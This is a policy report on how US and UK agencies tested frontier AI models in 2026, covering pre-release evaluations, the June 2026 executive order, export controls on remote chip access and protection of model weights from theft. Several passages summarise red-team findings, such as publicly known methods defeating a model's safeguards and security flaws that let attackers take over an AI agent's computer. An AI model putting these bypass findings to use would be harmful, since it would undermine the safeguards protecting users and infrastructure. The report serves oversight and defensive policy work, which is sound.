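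Testers can also use the time to build harder tests. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, the score no longer separates a capable model from a more capable one. Subject experts have to write new tasks, check that they can be solved, and run them on older models for comparison. A developer's forecast of its model's capabilities helps testers decide where to start. They can also rehearse on the developer's previous model, so that software problems don't use up the first week of access to the new one.

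Early notice gives the developer and the government time to agree, before testing begins, on who may see the model, where it will run, whether testers can examine its internal reasoning, and what they may publish. Classified tests need more preparation because the model must run on approved computers and the staff need clearances.

To plan its tests, the institute needs updates from the developer as well as a notice at the start of training, because schedules change. A run may end weeks late after hardware failures, or the developer may decide that an early version is good enough to release.

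### How CAISI and UK AISI test

CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated terms, which brought the total to five developers. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. According to NIST, CAISI is the US government's main contact for companies that want their commercial models tested.

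Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it is able to help. That ability matters because users sometimes get around safeguards, and a thief who copied the weights could try to remove them. Testing the safeguards themselves requires the version meant for customers.

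CAISI focuses on national security. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The findings inform the rest of the government and go to the developer, which may choose to improve the model. CAISI cannot order a change or hold up a release. Some of the 40 evaluations covered models that were still unreleased in May.

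Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, and it works in much the same way, with the developers' consent.

The two institutes have sometimes tested a model together. In November 2024 they published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about a model that Anthropic had released the month before. They tested its safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. Many of the cyber tasks required the model to break into a deliberately weak system and find hidden text.

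The model succeeded 32.5 percent of the time on the American institute's cyber tasks, slightly below the best comparison model's 35 percent. It scored 36 percent on the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, above the best comparison model's 29 percent. An agency that saw only one of these results could have misjudged whether the new model was an advance. The American testers also found that publicly known methods defeated the safeguards in most cases.

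The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They did not report any change Anthropic made as a result.

A later test did lead to changes, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user, and used that access mainly to learn how the system was built. After the release in July 2025, CAISI's testers found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. Their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

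UK AISI had begun work with OpenAI that May on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models that did not refuse requests. The testers submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by fixing software, changing how it enforced its policies and further training the filters that screen conversations.

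The ChatGPT Agent case supports early access, but it is weaker evidence for testing before release, because CAISI found the flaws after the product was released. The testers first needed time to understand the system. Notice during training could have let them do some of that work earlier, if OpenAI had been willing to explain an unfinished product.

### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 of the White House order sets up a second route to testing, separate from CAISI's agreements. It works as follows:

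1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model has reached that level, and the agencies can share assessments with developers "as appropriate".
3. A developer can approach the government while a model is still under development to find out whether it qualifies.
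4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Each step that involves a developer is voluntary.

Only the third step can happen during training, and the developer has to start it, since a compute provider's report would not trigger it. An early assessment could also be misleading, because a model might fall below the threshold in March and exceed it in May, after post-training. The order has no rule about repeating the assessment, so a cautious agency would treat an early "no" as provisional.

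Developers also cannot easily judge when to ask, since the threshold is classified. A company that has worked with the NSA may have a fair idea of where it is, but a newer company would have to either guess or ask about every strong model.

The order counts the 30 days back from release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give the model to selected banks and hospitals on October 1 and to the public on November 1, government access could begin on September 1. Counting from public release would move the start to October 2. The order doesn't say how long partners must have the model before the public gets it, so the extra time depends on the developer's plans.

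Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that provided access for three days would still comply with the order. The order doesn't specify what officials must do with their access, whether they owe the developer a report, or what should happen if they find something alarming.

The two American routes differ in several ways:

| | CAISI's agreements | Section 3 of the June order |
|---|---|---|
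| Developers | Five by May 2026 | Any that volunteer and have a covered model |
| Risks | National security risks generally | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Who judges the model | CAISI, with specialists from other agencies | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials |
| Access | Before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
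| Published results | Some, until June 2026 | None required |

A model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered by section 3, and only CAISI's agreements would provide for a test.

The civilian testers have a small part in the new process. The Commerce Department is consulted on its design but is not listed among those the NSA's director consults about individual models. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI already did, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed Wall Street Journal reporting.

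### Thirty days or ninety

An earlier draft reportedly provided for a 90-day review. In the time budget given above, pre-training ends 60 days before release, so the review would begin 30 days before pre-training ends. The developer would have had to hand over a partly trained model or delay the release.

The longer period would have suited testers who wanted to follow a model as it developed, and it would have given defenders more time to prepare. But for much of that period the agencies would have been examining a model that differed from the final product. A developer that waits an extra month or two can also lose customers to a rival. The shorter period also fits better with officials' request in August for nearly finished models.

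The shorter window makes notice during training more valuable, because the staff, the tasks and the terms have to be ready on the first day.

### Fewer published results and an unpublished framework

In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, Gizmodo reported. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its findings inside the government.

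The pause has lasted longer than the 60 days the order allowed for designing the framework. In November CAISI was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026).

An official confirmed that the administration finished the framework on time but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). On August 4, the White House briefed a group of companies that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Officials told them the text would stay private.

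Secrecy can reduce the number of models that reach the testers. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern in the industry that companies that weren't briefed may not volunteer for a review they know little about. In September more than 25 organizations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favored the largest developers and left everyone else uninformed, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The briefings had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies.

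Open-weight models also appear to be outside the framework, though outsiders can't be sure how far the exclusion goes without seeing the text. Excluding them is practical because early access for trusted partners makes most sense when the developer keeps control of the model, and many open-weight developers are foreign or too small to run a long review. But the case for testing before release is stronger for a capable open-weight model than for a closed one, because a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If it finds a serious problem in a model on its own servers, it can still restrict access or add safeguards.

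A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act has so far not led to the framework's release. After the suit, the administration reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project. Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

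Reviews of new models continued in the meantime. According to Forlini, the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available in advance. Neither company had to wait for the framework, which supports the view that existing relationships matter more than a formal procedure. But both were large companies that officials already knew.

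### Who tests first

Cairncross's office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

A senior administration official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official gave a second reason, "because they're American companies", and said the practice was policy for every new frontier model.

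Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. That is hard to reconcile with a policy that had supposedly applied all along. Both accounts could be right if British testers had received earlier models after the Americans but before release.

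The American position makes some sense. A model that can find flaws in widely used software endangers any government that hasn't yet patched its systems, and each additional organization with access adds a risk of leaks. But UK AISI is an odd organization to exclude first. It belongs to a close ally, had years of experience with unreleased models, and had tested models jointly with its American counterpart.

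Testing one after the other also takes longer. If each institute needs 30 days, consecutive tests take 60 days and simultaneous tests take 30. The earlier time budget has only 60 days between pre-training and release, and the developer also needs that time for post-training. In practice, the second institute would probably get a shorter period or test after release. The 2024 results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that some information is lost if a second group with different tasks doesn't get to test the model.

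By October 11 the administration had changed its mind. Developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That removed an American obstacle but gave UK AISI no right to access models. The episode suggests that a developer may withhold a model when Washington asks.

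### Secret or published testing

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, and officials do not seem to have defended the decision in detail. However, there are plausible reasons to keep parts of the process secret.

Test questions lose their value once they are public. They can end up in later models' training data, and those models then score well because they were trained on the answers. If a threshold is published, a developer could aim to score just below it. Attackers who read in a cyber test report that a model found weaknesses in a certain type of industrial equipment would know where to look before anyone has repaired it. A developer may also refuse access altogether if it expects a rival to read about its unreleased product.

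These are good reasons to protect the questions, the exact threshold and some of the results, but not to hide the procedure. Without revealing anything about the questions, officials could tell developers whom to contact, how long a review lasts, what kind of access officials want and how to dispute a finding. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it wrong to regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries more about overregulation, expected the closed process to become an arbitrary form of licensing.

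The choice of trusted partners also affects companies outside the review. A bank with early access can find and fix weaknesses that a competitor without access will discover later. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing partners based on what an organization does. Published criteria would let a rural hospital or a small utility see whether it qualified, without revealing how the NSA scores a model.

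It is harder to say whether civilians or an intelligence agency should run the tests. The NSA knows how hostile states attack computers and can compare a model's abilities with secret information about real operations, which CAISI can't do alone. But the NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking into other people's systems, so it may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Developers and foreign governments have some reason to want a tester without that interest.

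Civilian testing doesn't have to be public, and CAISI's agreements already allow classified work with specialists from other agencies. CAISI could run a joint test, keep the cyber tasks secret and publish a summary after release. The summary might list the risks examined, the time spent testing, whether the safeguards were on and what the developer fixed. The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained much of this, and it showed outsiders that the two institutes' cyber results supported different conclusions.

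The Federation of American Scientists wants outside assessors at centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They would not depend on money from the developers they assessed, and government agencies would keep the final decision. The assessors could improve the judgments, but buyers, smaller developers and the public would still not see the results unless someone published them.

### Changes since October 2026

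In October a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force began a 120-day effort, running to mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should deal with advanced AI. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). These warnings could help officials react to incidents, including those during development, but they differ from notice that a training run is planned or under way.

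CAISI has moved closer to the White House. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This might help a worrying result reach senior officials faster. It also makes it easier for those officials to influence which models CAISI tests and what it concludes, which outsiders would find hard to detect without published reports.

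Private auditors may soon do some of the checking. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also promised to have internal teams monitoring model safety by then, and minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January. These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor in December and still release its next model before the auditor had examined it.

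## What would security agencies do about foreign customers and weight theft?

If a compute provider reported that an unfamiliar foreign customer had rented enough chips for a frontier training run, US agencies could learn a lot about that customer. They would have more trouble stopping the run, because US export law has long treated renting out a computer differently from exporting one. If the report concerned a well-known American developer, the agencies could offer to help protect the model's weights from theft. The developer could decline, and many of the strongest protections take longer to install than a training run lasts.

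### Checking a foreign customer

Starting from the contract details in a provider's report, BIS and the intelligence agencies could try to answer four questions.

| Question | Where officials could look | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Do sanctions or export restrictions apply to the customer? | The Treasury's sanctions list; BIS's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that face special license requirements | A company founded last month isn't on any list |
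| Who owns it? | Company registers, bank records, intelligence about front companies | Stand-in owners and chains of holding companies |
| Can it afford the rental? | Its accounts, investors and source of payment | Honest investors may also want privacy |
| What is it training, and for whom? | The customer's own answers, the provider's usage records, intelligence about its staff and partners | The customer can lie, or sell the finished model to a military later |

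The Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own at least half of it. If one sanctioned party owned 30 percent of a customer and another owned 25 percent, an American provider generally couldn't serve that customer, even though neither party owned a majority.

A customer's funding is another useful clue. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 100,000 chips for 90 days would cost $432 million. A young company with no products and no known investors would have to explain the source of the money.

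The run's purpose is the hardest thing to establish, and even the provider may not know it. The NSA and CIA can collect intelligence on the customer abroad, and the FBI can investigate inside the United States and ask a court for access to stored data.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, gives an idea of how quickly agencies would act. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected its sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took over a criminal inquiry. In November 2026, the two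 departments were still promising to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

At least four months therefore passed between the start of the investigation and the request for records, while a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days on the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples. The comparison is a little unfair to BIS, because a smuggling investigation has to meet a higher standard of proof than a quick look at a customer. Even so, on-site checks in another country will rarely fit into a month.

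Lack of information may not have been the only cause of delay, since an agency can know enough to act and still wait for political reasons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported.

### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

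BIS once planned to collect reports on foreign customers routinely. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and of the people who ultimately own them, and make foreign resellers do the same. The identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers to hide the origin of their attacks. President Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreign customers' large training runs.

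Under the proposal, a provider would have had 15 days to report a deal that could lead to the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Its report would have identified the customer and given the expected FLOP, the start and end dates, and the customer's measures to protect the weights.

Customers normally sign a contract some time before they use the chips, so this could have given BIS early notice. If a provider signed a deal on April 1 for a run starting on May 1, and understood what the customer intended, BIS would have heard about the run by April 16.

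The proposal would also have let Commerce respond by banning or restricting cloud accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers from particular countries. The survey BIS sent developers the same month came with no comparable power.

The plan had weaknesses. Providers would have had to check large numbers of ordinary customers to find the few that train big models. Dishonest customers could have split their rentals between two providers or lied about their purpose, and others could have moved to a foreign provider to avoid the paperwork.

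BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. When President Trump revoked the Biden order, he removed the basis for the training-run reports but left in place his own 2021 order, which could still support the identity checks.

A more recent bill suggests that American cloud companies still have no general duty to report. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let these companies voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse of their services (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need".

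Companies have reason to want that clarity. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, generally forbids companies that sell computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena or other legal process. The law has exceptions, including one for emergencies, but a provider that merely finds a customer suspicious may have to spend the first few days consulting lawyers.

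### Remote access in export law

BIS has had little power to stop a Chinese customer from renting chips, even after identifying it. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, the agency concluded that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, because the provider sends the customer no controlled hardware, software or technology.

In a 2011 opinion, BIS concluded that a cloud provider did not need a license for foreign technicians to maintain its system, because the provider was not exporting its users' data to them. The agency reaffirmed its general position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It also considered that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they couldn't download it.

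A company in Beijing that couldn't legally buy 100,000 advanced chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia or Virginia. But export rules restrict Americans from supporting certain foreign weapons programs and military intelligence agencies, even when nothing crosses a border. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying computing power for AI training could fall under those rules if the provider knew of such a use. The customer's purpose therefore matters legally, but it is the fact officials find hardest to establish.

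The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a foreign data center takes on such a customer after receiving its chips, it needs a license too. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

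The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. If the chips in the earlier examples perform 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, each has a TPP of 16,000, and 750 of them reach the threshold.

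Running at 40 percent of full speed, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so a Chinese developer could not get close to a frontier training run with that many. Splitting the work between sites may not help, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that are linked to work as one.

The rule has an advantage over a reporting duty, which would let a company carry on while officials read its report. A data center that needs a license has to apply and wait for an answer, so BIS would learn about the customer before the computing starts and could refuse. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or face future export restrictions.

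A license application is still a poor guide to what a customer will train. It may describe two years of general computing, during which the customer could do several training runs. BIS would need to ask about those runs or require later reports as a condition of the license.

The rule also depends on what companies know. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers' ownership, but a front company that fools its provider might still go undetected. Some providers may also hesitate to come forward. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments, so a data center with an existing Chinese customer might worry that its application would be used as evidence against it.

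The rule also seems to leave a large gap within the United States. It governs exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, and a Chinese company can rent chips already in Virginia without any of these. Wiley's lawyers concluded that the rule materially narrows the older BIS position but does not entirely overturn it.

Congress could close the gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes BIS's controls, to cover foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. Senator Dave McCormick's office wrote that current law "does not explicitly address remote access" when it announced the Senate version (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

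The House passed its version of the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's legislative tracker. The Senate sent the bill to the Banking Committee and had not passed it by mid-November. If it became law, BIS would probably have to write detailed rules before cloud companies knew which customers needed a license.

Until then, officials who learn of a Chinese customer's large training run in an American data center have a few imperfect options. The Treasury could sanction the customer, which would bar American companies from serving it. That is a severe step against a company that may have done nothing illegal, and it could provoke Beijing. The FBI could open an investigation if it saw signs of a crime. Officials could also ask the provider to drop the customer, and a large provider with government contracts might well agree.

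Intelligence agencies may prefer to leave the run alone and watch it. A customer in Virginia is easier to observe than one using smuggled chips in China, and ending the contract would warn it that someone had noticed. But the customer would end up with a trained model that officials can't take back.

### What help against theft would involve

If a report is about OpenAI or Google, the agencies know who the customer is, and their concern is that someone else will copy the weights. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on June 5, sets out what the government could offer. It directed the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days (by October 3). The NSA is to work through its AI Security Center, which it created in 2023 to help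 protect AI systems.

In practice, such a partnership might include the following:

- **Threat briefings.** Officials tell the developer which foreign groups are targeting it, how they get in and what traces they leave. Some of this is secret, so the developer needs employees with security clearances or a version it can use without them.
- **Vetting of staff.** The government helps check people who will have access to the weights, for example for undisclosed ties to a foreign government.
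- **Joint exercises.** Government hackers try to steal the weights under agreed rules. They could target a dummy file, so that a mistake doesn't expose the real model.
- **Hardening of data centers.** Specialists look for weak points in buildings, networks and equipment, including equipment that a foreign manufacturer could control remotely.

The White House also mentions joint security research and technical support like that given to defense contractors. The NSA already offers those contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious addresses and scanning their internet-facing systems for flaws. It could extend these to an AI developer fairly quickly.

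Vetting staff is more delicate because many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who generally can't get US security clearances, and employers can't lawfully treat people as suspects because of their national origin. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the House intelligence committee that insider security should look at access, conduct and undisclosed affiliations while protecting civil liberties. He also argued in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that no private company could match a hostile state's capabilities and intelligence.

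The FBI would have a role because it is the main agency for counterintelligence inside the United States. It investigates spying and economic espionage, and its local offices can warn companies about suspicious approaches to their staff. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. According to Feith, Ding stole over 2,000 pages of Google's confidential AI documents while secretly setting up a company in China.

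Ding took technical documents about chips and computing systems. Prosecutors said he uploaded files for about a year, starting in May 2022, and Google discovered the activity only in late 2023. A thief with similar access to model weights could finish copying them long before investigators noticed.

### RAND's security levels

An offer of help is more useful if the developer and the agencies agree on what they are defending against. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, defines five security levels. Protection at each level would probably defeat attackers with a given amount of skill, money and time.

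| Level | Attack it should withstand | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
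| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels describe attacks, so a developer can't reach one just by buying a particular product. Nevo and colleagues identify 38 routes to the weights, including stolen passwords, bribed employees and physical break-ins, and an attacker needs only one that works. The researchers' early priorities include keeping copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and limiting how many people can reach them.

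RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states, and that getting there would take years and require help from national security agencies. This is a good argument for agencies to reach out to developers. A company can pay for better locks and monitoring, but it can't easily find out what a foreign intelligence service is planning.

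### Why protection has to come before the run

Weights exist from the start of training, although they are useless at that stage. Developers regularly save copies so that a hardware failure doesn't ruin the run, and a thief could steal any of them. A copy from day 100 of a 145-day run is the product of about 69 percent of the run's computation, so someone with enough chips could finish the training at much lower cost than starting from scratch.

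A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it over a connection of one gigabit per second in about four and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying takes more than 18 days, which gives monitoring staff a reasonable chance of noticing. But the developer has to design its systems around such a limit, because staff and customers also need to move data in and out.

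If an agency receives notice 30 days before a 29-day run starts, it has 59 days until pre-training ends. That is enough time to give a threat briefing, scan for obvious flaws and review who can access the weights, but not to redesign a data center, and it may not be enough to vet several hundred employees. An exercise that finds a serious flaw is of limited use if fixing it means shutting down the cluster mid-run.

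Agencies would therefore do better to start when a new cluster is being built than when a run is announced. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), written by lawyers for data center developers, recommends practical security steps throughout a project. It notes that data centers hold concentrated sensitive data and depend on control systems that an attacker could manipulate. The cluster reports required by President Biden's order would have helped, since they weren't tied to a particular run.

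Notice of a run still has some value for a developer that is already well protected. Officials could watch for foreign interest in the project during the weeks when the weights become valuable, and have someone ready to take reports of an intrusion.

Early notice may help most with newcomers. Feith argues that Washington has no systematic way to recognize when a company has become important enough for foreign spies to target. Officials often find out when the company wins a defense contract or suffers a break-in. A report that a little-known startup had rented 100,000 chips would be a much earlier sign, and an agency could then give the company a named contact and offer a security assessment.

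### Has any outreach happened?

The clearest public example is a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models since 2024.

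The agencies said the companies sent requests through several cloud providers and resellers so that no single provider would see the whole pattern. The agencies advised American developers to detect and block the activity, change how their models respond to suspicious users, and share intelligence with one another. Sharing intelligence makes sense because several developers together could recognize a campaign that may look to any one of them like a few hundred harmless accounts.

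The advisory shows that agencies can collect information on a threat and turn it into advice. It is weaker evidence of the outreach that a training notice might prompt, because the agencies published it for everyone, about two years after the activity they described had begun. Distillation also requires answers from a working model, usually one already on sale, so it becomes a threat later than weight theft does. Early notice could still give a company time to set up account checks before release.

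Evidence of closer help is harder to find because the White House memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish which companies have partnerships or what those companies receive. Secrecy is sensible for the details of a company's defenses, but it means outsiders can't easily tell whether the agencies met the October deadline.

Former officials who testified to Congress in July 2026 were unimpressed by the effort up to then. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The White House had given the FBI and intelligence agencies specific orders to protect quantum research but had not created an equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI.

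Divided responsibility could also slow the response, because a company that finds something suspicious needs a single contact it can reach at any hour. The memorandum assigns the partnerships to four sets of officials, who are asked to coordinate "when practicable". The FBI is not one of the four, even though it would normally investigate a suspected spy on a developer's staff.

### Why a developer might refuse

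Companies have good reasons to accept help, especially warnings they couldn't get elsewhere, but they also have reasons to be careful. The partnerships are voluntary, but the same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) lists those terminations as a main point for contractors.

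Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for threat-intelligence sharing. An agency could therefore keep warning a company about threats after a dispute over its contracts, but the company would depend on a temporary exception when it might need help most.

The NSA is in an awkward position because its AI Security Center would help a developer find weaknesses, while its director decides under the June order whether the developer's model counts as a covered frontier model. Commerce also applied export controls to two Anthropic models in the same month as the memorandum. A developer could reasonably wonder whether officials would later use what it told them about its poor security to justify restricting its product.

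A cautious company would probably accept information from the government, such as briefings and lists of malicious addresses, before it let government hackers into its network or gave officials a list of its staff. But the more intrusive kinds of help are more likely to uncover a serious weakness.

Congress addressed similar distrust in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. The law protects certain security information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security from public-records requests and limits how officials can use it. A comparable rule for AI developers could stop agencies from using a voluntary security assessment as grounds for a restriction. It would need an emergency exception so that officials could act on evidence that a thief was already copying the weights.

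## What did Washington do in 2026 with early knowledge of powerful models?

In 2026 US officials knew about several powerful models before the public could use them, and they responded in different ways. In April they worked with Anthropic to get Claude Mythos Preview to companies that could use it to repair their software. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6.

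| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials knew before release | Its unusual hacking ability | The launch date, according to Anthropic | Its abilities, which OpenAI had shown them |
| Who acted | Treasury and security agencies | Commerce, with the Treasury and the White House | Two White House offices |
| Authority | None needed | Export-control law | None cited |
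| What happened | Selected companies got the model first | Both models went offline worldwide for over two weeks | Selected partners got the model about two weeks early |

### Giving defenders a head start

Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software, including code that experts had studied for decades, and combine them into a complete attack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and coordinated with US security agencies. Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial companies through Project Glasswing. After consulting the agencies, it gave access to about 40 more American software companies.

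A company with early access runs the model on its own code. Its engineers check the flaws it finds, write fixes and send them to customers, who have to install them. The head start lasts until attackers get a model of similar ability. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks found and fixed flaws this way. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, suggest that defenders may have needed only a few weeks.

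Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response, largely because attacks using Mythos could threaten the financial system. Officials questioned company heads, and the Treasury met with bank chiefs. None of this required special legal powers, because Anthropic was willing to cooperate and banks have their own reasons to fix weak software.

The government's own access was less orderly. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) notes that in April CISA still did not have the model, while the NSA was using it even though the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

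The hard part was choosing the partners, because each additional company could repair more software but also increased the risk that access would leak. Foreign governments and businesses wanted the model too, and some weeks before June Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic then told officials that about 50 more had been added.

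One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, identifies it as SK Telecom. SK Telecom said the suspicion had no basis. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic cut off access quickly once the government asked.

The dispute damaged trust before Fable 5 came out. The White House threatened Anthropic with export controls around the start of June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The Washington Post reported that the NSA was also pushing for emergency controls before the launch. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and that a warning from Amazon reportedly set off the controls.

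### Had any agency tested Fable 5?

On June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Fable 5 was open to the public and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected Glasswing partners could use it.

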